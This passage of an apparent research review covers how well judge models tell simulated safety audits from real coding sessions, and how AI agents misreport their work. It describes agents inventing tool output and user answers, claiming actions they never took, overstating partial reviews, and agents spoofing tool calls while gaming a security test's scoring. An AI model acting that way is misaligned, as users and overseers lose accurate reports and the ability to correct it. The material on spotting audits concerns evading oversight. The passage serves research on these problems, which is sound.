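The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often the tested models mention that they might be in a test, though a model can suspect this without saying so. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used this count in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it.

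Researchers can also show a model a finished transcript and ask how realistic it is. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried this with Sonnet 4.5 in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, and the model sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. A low rating for a simulated session is hard to interpret if real sessions get low ratings too, so the researchers preferred to have a model compare two transcripts.

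### Realism win rate

In the comparison, a judge model reads one simulated transcript and one real one, and ranks them by realism. The prompt states that one of the two is synthetic. The realism win rate is

w = (pairs in which the judge ranks the simulated transcript as more realistic) / (all pairs)

The judge is wrong in exactly those pairs, so its accuracy is 1 − w. A realism win rate of 20% means the judge is right 80% of the time, and a rate of 50% means it does no better than chance.

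A win rate well above 50% means that the judge noticed some difference between the simulated and real sessions but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The same applies to StableToolBench's annotators, who leaned towards simulated responses.

The judge is often the same model as the target, because auditors want to know what the target itself could recognise. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues suggest that spontaneous remarks give a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and that asking a model to compare simulated and real sessions probably gives something closer to an upper bound. A model that has to pick out the simulation will look for signs it might ignore while fixing a bug.

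### The same tasks with real and simulated tools

An audit can look artificial because of its task or because of its environment, which includes the user's messages and the tool results. A model that finds an unguarded copy of its own weights may suspect a test even if the directory listings are realistic. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI separated the two by taking tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and rerunning them in a simulation. Because the real and simulated sessions covered the same tasks, differences between them should come mainly from the environment.

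Souly and colleagues had a language model summarise the task in each real session. A target model then worked on that task while Sonnet 4.5 simulated the tools. The system prompt and tools imitated those of Claude Code, which the team had studied by intercepting its requests to Anthropic's servers. The target model then compared simulated sessions with real ones, giving a short explanation before each answer.

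Most of the models did worse than chance. The best judge, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which corresponds to a realism win rate of 38%. This comparison included only Anthropic's models.

However, the real sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. Both sessions therefore came from the same model only when Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. Opus 4.5 compared its own work in a simulation with Sonnet 4.5's work on a real machine. The two models write and plan differently, so the judge could tell the sessions apart by differences unrelated to the tools. Those differences could have helped it if it associated one style with tests, or misled it if its own style seemed more natural.

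Kissane and colleagues have some evidence that this matters less than it might seem. They ran ten audits with Sonnet 4.5 as the target and ten with DeepSeek v3.2, then had both models judge all twenty. The judges differed greatly in how well they detected audits, but the choice of target made no notable difference to either judge. However, the test was small, used a single scenario, and had different tasks from the real sessions.

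Ahlqvist and colleagues held the task fixed more tightly. They collected 50 Claude Code sessions from research fellows at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and re-created each one:

1. They cut the real session just before the user's second message, which left one request and the agent's work on it.
2. They gave the first message to the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the basis for a simulated session.
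3. The target worked on the request while the auditor wrote the tool results.
4. The target then judged the simulated session against the original for the same task, once in each order. This made 100 judgments per target.

Each session had only one user message, taken from the real session, so the auditor had little chance to give itself away as a simulated user. It mainly had to invent the system prompt, the tools and their results.

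The team also tried two methods for making the simulation more realistic. In critique refinement, a copy of the target criticises each of the auditor's messages or tool results, and the auditor revises it. The other method, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding harness such as Claude Code while the auditor still simulates the environment. With Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, even the better method had a win rate below 20%, meaning the judges were right more than 80% of the time.

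The 100 judgments come from 50 pairs, each judged twice, so the effective sample is smaller than 100. If 50 independent pairs gave a win rate of 20%, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 11% to 33%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing.

In a second comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues paired every simulated session with each of the 50 real ones, giving 2,500 pairs per target. The table shows the results for Petri without either method for raising realism.

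| Target and judge | Realism win rate | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1% | 85.9% |

Haiku 4.5, a small model, was barely better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones, while Opus 4.8 was right in about six out of seven pairs. With critique refinement, the simulated sessions' win rate rose to 27.1% for Opus 4.8 and 32.9% for Opus 4.7. It rose less for Sonnet 4.6, to 33.1%.

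Only 50 of the 2,500 pairs shared a task. For Opus 4.7, ordinary Petri had a win rate of 15% on those pairs and 21.8% across all pairs. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a shared task may also make the simulated session easier to identify, because the judge can compare how a real repository responded to a request with how the auditor imagined it would. When the tasks differ, an unusual real task may look more artificial than a routine simulated one.

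### Real material in a simulated session

Kissane and colleagues gave their auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, so it didn't have to invent everything. They tested it on five scenarios about reward hacking, which here means changing a test so that it passes instead of fixing the code. In each scenario, the user asked the target to make a failing test pass without editing the test, but no correct code could do that.

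Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits with the library and compared them with the first author's own Claude Code sessions. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, the target and the judge. The average win rate was 4.6% for ordinary Petri and 32.8% with the real material, so the judge's accuracy fell from about 95% to about 67%.

The 32.8% measures a mixture of genuine and invented text, so this improvement doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 became better at inventing tool output. With a real codebase, the auditor can copy a file when the target opens it, including the old comments and awkward function names that make it look used, but it still has to invent the output of a command that runs the code.

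Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used even more real material. They took real coding sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection, cut them partway through, and had an auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges with the target. After the cut, the auditor wrote the user's messages and the tool results.

The judge compared these continuations with a separate set of 30 real sessions. The continuations had a win rate of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for the real sessions they continued. When the auditor built the same kinds of scenario from scratch, the win rate was 0.29.

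The judge saw the real beginning of each session along with the continuation, so the 0.42 is a score for both together. Lim and Neo found that differences between the underlying sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the continuations' win rates, while the choice of target and scenario accounted for less than 1%. A short invented passage therefore had little effect on how realistic a session looked to the judge, at least when most of the transcript was genuine.

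### Cues that judges cite

Kissane and colleagues read the reasoning of the Sonnet 4.5 judge on one reward-hacking scenario, in cases where it had correctly picked out the audit. They chose four recurring reasons and had another model count how often each came up:

- the session was "too clean"
- the user behaved unrealistically
- the scenario put artificial pressure on the target
- the tool results were inconsistent

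Real prompts, tools and codebases made the judge much less likely to flag a session as too clean. The judge also flagged the user and artificial pressure less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues think this increase occurred because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of. An invented project with three short files looks suspiciously tidy but is easier to keep consistent than a copy of a real library with hundreds of files, where the auditor may lose track of which version of a function the target has already edited.

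Tidiness probably helped the simulated responses in StableToolBench, where annotators judged one response at a time. The Sonnet 4.5 judge saw a whole simulated session next to a real one that had many failed commands, irrelevant files and warnings. The absence of these is easier to notice in a whole session than in a single response.

Two of the four cues are unrelated to tool results. The judge's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its answer, since a model can write a plausible explanation for a choice it made on other grounds.

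Targets occasionally notice odd values even without a real session to compare against. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, remarked that an invented hash looked like a "fake mocked value". The auditor had presumably written a string that was too regular, or random in a way that real hashes are not. Targets voiced such suspicions in only five of the 900 audits, and never stated outright that they were in a test.

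### Why the results differ

The table shows how often judges picked out the simulated session in three of the studies, along with the conditions that varied most.

| Study | Judge | Tool results | Task | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Claude models up to Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, with an imitation of Claude Code's prompt and tools | Ordinary work, same tasks in both sets | 62% at most |
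| Kissane and colleagues, ordinary Petri | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, inventing everything | Impossible test, unlike the real sessions | 95.4% |
| Kissane and colleagues, real material | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5, with real codebases to copy | Impossible test, unlike the real sessions | 67.2% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, better single method | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Ordinary work, same task in each pair | Over 80% |

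In both earlier studies, Sonnet 4.5 judged sessions and wrote the tool results. It was right 95.4% of the time in one and at most 62% in the other, so a difference in judging ability can't explain the gap. The scaffold explains some of it. When Souly and colleagues compared their simulation with ordinary Petri on sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 picked ordinary Petri as the more test-like 74% of the time.

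The tasks probably explain much of the rest. An unfixable test and a user who forbids the obvious shortcut look like a trap, however real the files are. Kissane and colleagues saw a stronger effect in a scenario where an agent learns that its operators are about to shut it down. Even with the library of real material, the win rate was close to 0% against a mixed set of real conversations. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and the real material then added only about four points. Souly and colleagues' sessions also became easy to recognise when the task was to help with sensitive safety research, and the judges often cited the high stakes.

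Both sessions in each of Ahlqvist and colleagues' pairs had the same ordinary task, so unusual tasks can't explain their results. Their judges were newer, and stronger judges generally did better in these studies. In the table of 2,500 pairs, the simulated sessions' win rate falls steadily from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8 as judge. In another experiment, with Opus 4.7 as auditor and a wider range of scenarios, simulated sessions won 66% of their pairs when Haiku 4.5 was the judge, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 3% with Opus 4.7.

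These comparisons change both the target and the judge, so some of the fall may come from how stronger targets behave in a simulation. A stronger target might run more checks, for example, which would give the auditor more chances to make a mistake. In the test with Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2, the two judges scored the same transcripts very differently, which suggests that the judge matters more.

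The auditor in the re-creations also had less information. Souly and colleagues based each task on a summary of the complete session, which could mention files and problems that came up later. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave their auditor only the first message. If that message asks for a new tab on a dashboard, the auditor has to invent the dashboard's code, and the judge can compare it with the real code.

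The win rate also depends on which model is the auditor. Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated the same 50 tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target and different models writing the tool results. With ordinary Petri, the win rate ranged from 9% with GPT-5.4 as the auditor to 22% with Opus 4.7. It was 17% with the newer Opus 4.8, so a more recent model doesn't necessarily write more convincing output.

The choice of real sessions for comparison can raise or lower a simulated session's measured realism. When Kissane and colleagues had models compare real conversations with each other, Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked harmful requests as less realistic than routine coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A simulated session would therefore tend to be judged more realistic when compared with real conversations about harmful subjects than with real coding sessions.

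Real sessions scored 0.43 in Lim and Neo's test, so 50% isn't always the right benchmark. Their from-scratch audits were 21 points below 50%, but only 14 points below the real sessions in the same test. The comparison of all 50 re-creations with all 50 originals doesn't need this correction, because if the originals were compared with each other, every win for one would be a loss for another, and their average would be exactly 50%.

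### How stable the judgments are

Win rates also vary with the order of the transcript and the choice of judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the same transcripts with the conversation placed before or after the system prompt and tool definitions. The order affected win rates, especially for Opus 4.7, but DISH still scored higher than ordinary Petri. Win rates also changed when GPT-5.5 judged the Opus 4.8 sessions and Opus 4.8 judged the GPT-5.5 sessions, but both judges still rated the improved simulations as more realistic than the ordinary ones.

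The judgments can contradict each other. Averaged over five sets of auditors and instructions, ordinary Petri sessions won 15.8% of their comparisons with the real originals, slightly more than the 13.6% that DISH sessions won. But when the judge compared DISH sessions directly with ordinary Petri sessions, it chose DISH 59.2% of the time. If realism were a single quantity that the judge measured reliably, the better simulation would win by both methods.

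Ahlqvist and colleagues looked for the same contradiction in individual tasks and found it in 13 of 250 cases. In all 13, the DISH session lost to the real session in both orders and beat the Petri session in both orders, but the Petri session won once and lost once against the real session. The researchers suggest that different transcripts are realistic in different ways. For example, a DISH session might have a convincing system prompt but a badly invented test run, and the judge might give more weight to one or the other depending on which sessions it is comparing.

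Some of these cases may simply reflect the order in which the judge saw the sessions. A session that wins in one order and loses in the other hasn't clearly beaten the other one. These contradictions are a good reason not to rank two simulation methods on a difference of two or three points, but they don't cast much doubt on the larger result that Opus 4.8 can usually find the real session.

A judge can tell real sessions from simulated ones more easily when it sees the two transcripts side by side. In a standard model of perception, a judge that is right in 80% of pairs would correctly classify only about 72% of single transcripts. The model assumes that each transcript gives the judge a noisy impression of realism, that these impressions follow bell curves of equal width for real and simulated sessions, and that the judge uses the best threshold. A judge that rates many real sessions as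 tests would do worse, and so might a reviewer with no real counterpart for comparison.

A comparison can also give the judge clues unrelated to realism. When Kissane and colleagues hid one simulated conversation among many real ones, the judge mentioned that the simulated one was longer than the rest. They suspected that the judge was just picking the odd one out, and settled on pairs partly to make this harder.

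### Tool results within a whole transcript

A win rate for whole transcripts measures the realism of the invented tool results only indirectly. The judge also sees the system prompt, the tool definitions, the user's messages and the target's own text. In some of the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, that text includes claims about actions the target never took. Any of these could make the simulation easier to detect or more convincing.

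To check how much of DISH's benefit came from the real harness's system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders, Ahlqvist and colleagues removed them before judging. DISH still scored higher than ordinary Petri for most targets, but for Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly all the improvement disappeared. That judge had apparently responded to those features of the harness rather than to anything in the simulated work.

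Testing one tool result at a time would be more direct. Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote a prompt for a detector that reads a coding session up to a certain point and then the next tool result. They tell the detector that about half of the results come from real tools and half from a language model, and ask it to score the result from 0 (certainly simulated) to 1 (certainly real). This is the closest match to the case of a single fabricated result, but they don't report how often the detector is right.

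## Fabricated results and actions found in agent transcripts

Unlike emulators, agents normally have no instructions to invent tool results, yet researchers who compare agents' reports with their transcripts find results that no tool returned and actions that never took place. The cases fall into three kinds, which the coding agent with the date bug and the 42 tests can illustrate:

- The agent never runs the tests but writes "42 passed in 3.1s". This is an invented tool output.
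- The agent writes that it emailed the results to a colleague, and the transcript contains no call that could have sent an email. This is a claimed action with no matching call.
- The agent runs the tests for one module, sees them pass and reports that the whole program works. This is an overstated account of work partly done.

Invented tool output is the kind of fabrication most similar to an emulator's output, because in both cases a model writes the text that a tool might have returned, including its layout, names and numbers. When an agent claims an action it did not take, it often does so in a single sentence of its own words, which does not have to match a tool's format. An overstated account relies largely on genuine output, but the agent draws a false conclusion from it. The realism scores of emulators are therefore most relevant to invented outputs, whereas most of the cases that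 researchers have counted are overstated accounts.

### Invented tool output

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by Transluce, a research organisation that examines AI behaviour, describes a clear case from real use. The study covered 8,600 coding sessions. In one, a user had started a planning workflow in which the agent was supposed to interview them and save their answers to a file. Other agents would later treat the decisions in that file as final. The agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken.

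1. The agent called the tool sixteen times. Each time, the result stated that the user had answered, with nothing where the answer should have been.
2. After each empty result, the agent's reasoning named a specific choice the user had supposedly made, such as "Keep both versions". The agent repeated each choice to the user as the user's own decision.
3. The agent wrote the choices into the file and committed it to the project's version history.
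4. Its closing summary listed a dozen product decisions.
5. The user replied that they were confused, because the agent had never asked them anything, and wanted to know where the answers came from. The agent then admitted that it had made up all the decisions.

The agent really made all sixteen calls, and each returned an empty observation. A reader who checked only that each claimed question had a matching call would not have noticed that the agent made up the answers. Like an emulator, the agent took a question and its context and supplied a suitable answer.

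The user could tell the answers were made up because they were supposed to be the user's own. An agent that read the file later would not have known this, and its instructions in the workflow were to rely on the contents.

Other agents in Transluce's severe cases claimed that a review had passed before it finished, or made up a person's approval. An invented verdict or approval can be just the word "approved", so it is hard to write an implausible one, whereas an invented test run needs believable names and timings.

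In one of the simulated audits in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, the target, Claude Opus 4.8, produced a more elaborate forgery by presenting an invented PGP block as an encrypted message. PGP is an encryption program that outputs a block of apparently random characters between a standard header and footer. Nobody can tell by looking whether such a block contains a message. The recipient would discover the problem when they tried to decrypt it, but the person who had asked for the encryption would see the sort of text they expected.

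### Claimed actions with no matching call

Opus 4.8 also reported actions it hadn't taken in two other audits from the same experiment. In one, it told a director that a compliance notice had gone to two named recipients, but it had no email tool and had only written a file. In the other, it reported "Action taken: replied to Walters" without making a tool call.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found all three cases in simulated sessions while comparing ordinary Petri audits with audits made more realistic by critique refinement. Two judge models scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, and the researchers grouped four of these as misreporting in long workflows. With the more realistic audits, the number of Opus 4.8 transcripts that scored at least 5 on any of the four rose from 5 to 14, out of about 149. For Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 11 to 17.

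Those counts include more than fabrications. Some high scores were for skipping an approval step that the system prompt required, and in one audit Opus 4.8 relayed product details that the auditor had made up.

Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the increase for Opus 4.8 to longer audits with more tools and procedures, which gave the model more work that it could misreport. The share of its audits that ran to the 30-turn limit rose from 6% to 46%. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5's share rose from 18% to 72%, yet it described its tool use literally in the transcripts the researchers read. In one audit, it filed a shift log that reviewed its own actions.

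These transcripts are good evidence that a current model can claim an action it had no means of performing, but weak evidence of how often Opus 4.8 would do so in real use. The scenarios were simulated and came from a collection written to bring out bad behaviour, and the researchers picked these transcripts because their scores had risen the most.

A false claim of this kind can also appear in a list of true ones. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent reported adding a tooltip, a short explanation that pops up on screen, in seven places. One was a button on a chart, but the agent had never attached the tooltip to it. The agent had created the tooltip and imported it into the chart's code, so someone looking for signs of work on the chart would have found some.

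### Overstated accounts of partial work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overstatement with a test suite called OverclaimBench. They gave agents a folder of files to review and compared what the agents said they had read with what had actually entered their context. The five scenarios were:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
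- a review of a company's cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next two weeks or so of work, based on its backlog (519 files)

Each set of files was small enough to fit in the context window of every proprietary model in the test. Nothing was broken or missing, so an agent could do what the user asked. In the prompt, the user also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

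The researchers tested eight proprietary models in their makers' coding harnesses and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened by an agent if any tool result contained at least one line found only in that file. This standard is generous, because it was enough for a search to happen to return one such line, or for a subagent (a second agent to which the first had delegated part of the work) to read the file. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the final reply and any saved report, along with the list of opened and unopened files, and classified the agent's account.

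Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. That share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers also planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a service that stored and returned full payment card numbers. The table shows how often agents failed to report them.

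| Files opened and account given | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The misses came mainly from not reading the evidence, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others. The 1.8-fold difference also pools scenarios with easy and hard defects, so part of it may reflect which scenarios the agents tended to leave unfinished.

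Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find. But their users knew somebody still had to look at the remaining files. After one proof review, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

The amount of work behind the false claims varied widely. In a release check, Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files, found three of the four defects and stated that it had read all 221, "not a sample". The fourth defect was in one of the 46 files it had not opened. In a proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single file and reported that it had read all 240 in full. That report is almost entirely fabricated, since 239 of the readings it claims never happened.

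Some accounts were misleading even though every sentence in them was true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" in a release check. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. Models differed in whether they omitted the gap or falsely claimed complete coverage. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. Opus 5 always mentioned the gap or falsely claimed complete coverage, and it made the false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete runs.

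Smyth and colleagues also found something closer to an emulator's output. They gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step with the condition that the standard argument needs, instead of the weaker one in the file, and didn't mention the change. The faulty step was also the only one in the file without a justification, but in these runs the model reported that every step had one.

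The tool had returned the file's real text, so the model didn't need to guess its contents. It still described the file it would have expected, which is roughly what an emulator produces when it has to guess. Smyth and colleagues offer the interpretation that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

#### Delegated reading

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to use subagents raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but misleading reviews still fell from about 46% to 31% of all runs.

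A main agent may have difficulty accurately reporting which files its subagents skipped. It calls a subagent through a tool, so the subagent's report comes back as an observation. If the subagent overstates how much it read, the main agent receives a false statement where real tool results appear, and can pass it on without inventing anything itself. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 system card (the safety report published with the model) that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

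The rates in OverclaimBench aren't typical of agents' work in general. The researchers chose large, nested collections with scattered defects partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The classification was stable. When the judge classified each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs.

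### Rates in ordinary coding sessions

Transluce took its 8,600 sessions from its own staff's use of coding agents and from *SWE-chat*, the public collection that Lim and Neo used for their audits. The *SWE-chat* pipeline automatically finds sessions that open-source developers have put in public repositories. The collection contained about 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls when its creators described it.

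Transluce looked for "overselling", which it defines as communication that would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the transcript supports. The accurate account must also have been available to the agent. A session counts as severe if the false claim had serious consequences, such as untested code going into production, or if it was flagrant. Inventing a result with no basis counts as flagrant.

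To build the judge, Transluce had Claude Fable draft detailed instructions from a description and some annotated transcripts. Researchers edited the instructions, tried them on 100 random sessions and read the cases marked severe. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it, and the researchers used the disagreements to revise the instructions. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

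| Source of sessions | Sessions judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own use | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce reports severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of *SWE-chat* sessions, or roughly 86 sessions. This rate doesn't measure how often agents invent tool output, because a severe case can also be an ordinary overstatement with serious consequences, and an agent can invent a minor detail without its session counting as severe.

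The 34.7% includes some very mild cases. In one, a user complained that a link was missing from a page. The agent found that the code had never gone live, deployed it and tested several functions successfully. It then listed the link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Transluce counts this as overselling but calls it a close decision. The user could check for the link by looking at the page.

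Claude Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the *SWE-chat* sessions in this comparison, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model. Transluce warns against ranking the models by their individual rates, because people used them for different tasks. The two sources also had different users and projects, which may explain the large gap between them.

Yang and colleagues reached a similar figure by manual review. They drew 500 random sessions from *SWE-chat*, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435 reports. One author compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the annotations. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 33% to 42%).

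The two figures measure different things because Transluce judged whole sessions, which can contain many reports, while Yang and colleagues judged one report at a time and also counted faulty technical explanations. Both drew on the same collection, so they aren't independent samples of how people use agents. Still, a model judge and human annotators both found misreporting in about a third of the cases they examined.

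#### How the three kinds compare

Yang and colleagues used a different set of reports for a breakdown by type. They started with passages that other researchers had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the error or corrected it. They could classify 339 such claims.

Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of them. In one case, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for its host program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it. False statements about which actions had taken place made up 3.8%.

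The closest category to invented tool output is misreported check results, at 6.2%, but it includes genuine output that an agent misread. One agent ran a code checker and kept only a summary line of its output, which showed 236 files examined and no fixes applied. That line could appear whether or not there were errors, but the agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error.

These shares cover only the misreports that users noticed. Overstated success is easy to notice once the plugin hangs or the page doesn't load. But if an agent invents a test run for code that happens to work, nothing goes wrong and the user has no reason to object. Invented results could therefore be more common than the breakdown shows.

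#### What developers have reported

Researchers were studying models' false claims about their actions before the current models came out. In April 2025, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which found that the model claimed to have run code when it hadn't. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as confirmation that models claim to have taken actions they never took.

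OpenAI later attributed such claims by o3 to its training. According to Smyth and colleagues' account of the GPT-5 system card, the graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for reporting that it couldn't do them. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and they still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. But those reviews were tedious rather than impossible, so the training may have worked for impossible tasks without carrying over to tedious ones.

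Recent system cards track this behaviour. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

### Whether readers believed the claims

Transluce, Yang and colleagues, Smyth and colleagues, and Ahlqvist and colleagues all measured or described how often agents fabricate, but none of them measured how many readers believed a false claim. The frequency of fabrications does not indicate how convincing they are. A forgery that occurs in one session in a thousand might still fool everyone who reads it.

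Yang and colleagues come closest, because their cases include real users' reactions. In several, the user seems to have accepted the report until something else contradicted it. One agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository, and the user questioned this because the original pull request, where the changes should have appeared, still showed conflicts. Another user noticed a problem in the report itself, where pending tasks went from 6 to 14 after the agent added four. Yang and colleagues didn't count how many users found out in each way or determine how many recipients of the 162 flawed reports had accepted them.

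After objecting, users needed an average of 4.3 more messages (median 3) to get the problem corrected. These figures reflect only the effort of correcting misreports that users discovered, and an undiscovered misreport could do much more harm or none.

Transluce's definition depends on whether a reasonable user would be misled. Opus 5 made that judgment, so the 34.7% is a model's estimate of what could mislead people. Transluce also looked at users' replies when judging some cases, but found the replies hard to interpret because some sessions ended early and some users took back their complaints.

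In OverclaimBench, the judge had the list of unopened files when it read each report, so it could not have been fooled. Smyth and colleagues used no human readers. The defects they planted show how much a user who trusted the report would have missed, which helps estimate the harm but not the chance that a user would trust it.

The simulated audits had no human reader either. The director who received the false news about the compliance notice was a character played by the auditor, which had written the environment and could know that no email tool existed. The realism win rates in the same study don't show whether a reader would believe the agent's false report, because a judge could believe or disbelieve it whether they picked the session as real or simulated.

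The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could show people genuine and fabricated reports from real sessions, one at a time and without the tool records, and ask whether the work described had taken place. The share of fabrications that readers accepted would directly test Premise 3 and the conclusion together, provided the readers also saw enough genuine reports to show whether they simply believed everything.

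### Intent

Smyth and colleagues defined overclaiming so that they wouldn't have to decide what an agent intended. A claim counts as overclaiming if the agent's own context contradicts it, whether the agent lied, lost track or never checked. Transluce similarly treats invented results as flagrant even if nothing in the transcript indicates what the agent believed.

The case of the sixteen empty answers shows why this is sensible. The agent's reasoning, which wasn't addressed to the user, also stated that the user had chosen particular options. An agent that planned to deceive would more likely have noted somewhere that the answers were missing. The agent's later admission doesn't show whether it had noticed the problem earlier. It wrote the admission after the user had complained and with the empty results in its context, so it could have written the same thing either way.

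Halstead and Westover offer evidence on the other side. They asked o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, to do demanding tasks such as working through a program exactly as written. They report that when models are asked for something beyond their abilities, their reasoning often reveals intentional deception. They add that when a model doesn't write out its reasoning, it can be unclear whether a false answer comes from hallucination, a tendency to please the user or a deliberate lie.

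Smyth and colleagues describe, but didn't test, two ways training could produce false reports without any plan to deceive. If graders can't tell a finished task from a convincing claim that it is finished, training rewards the claim. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports, training doesn't distinguish doing the work from announcing it, and the difference only appears later on longer or duller tasks. Imitation may also contribute. People who write "replied to Walters" in a work log have usually done so, and a model trained on such text may learn to end a task with that sentence even when it hasn't sent a reply.

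The clearest sign of deliberate fabrication comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game the scoring of a security test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and had been testing ways to tamper with them.

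Intent could affect how convincing a fabrication is. An agent that fills a gap with whatever text seems likely behaves much like an emulator and may leave the same kinds of errors. But if an agent expects someone to check its transcript, it has a reason to find and remove those errors.

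## How far results on emulators carry over to an agent's fabrications

The realism studies measure only how realistic an emulator's output seems to judges. How far their results carry over to an agent's fabrications also depends on how closely an agent that invents a result resembles an emulator, and how closely a busy user resembles those judges.

### Premises 1 and 2: the output and its writer

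Premise 1, that emulators produce plausible observations, is best supported for single responses, where StableToolBench's annotators tended to favour the simulated ones. The support is weaker for whole sessions, where the strongest judge models identified most of the simulations.

Premise 2 is right that an agent and an emulator are the same kind of text generator, but they work from different inputs. An emulator such as TRUSTEE's is given the session so far (τ) and its own prompt (Ω). An agent that invents a result has τ but no Ω, so it has no instructions to use realistic values or stay consistent with earlier results. The same model might write a convincing test log with Ω and a careless one without it. Premise 2 therefore shows that an agent can write a convincing forgery, but not that it will whenever it fabricates something.

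### Premise 3: how people review an agent's work

Three user studies from 2026 give some evidence on Premise 3, that people often judge an agent's work by its plausibility. All three asked people to judge or complete an agent's work that looked finished but was sometimes flawed, though none used forged tool output.

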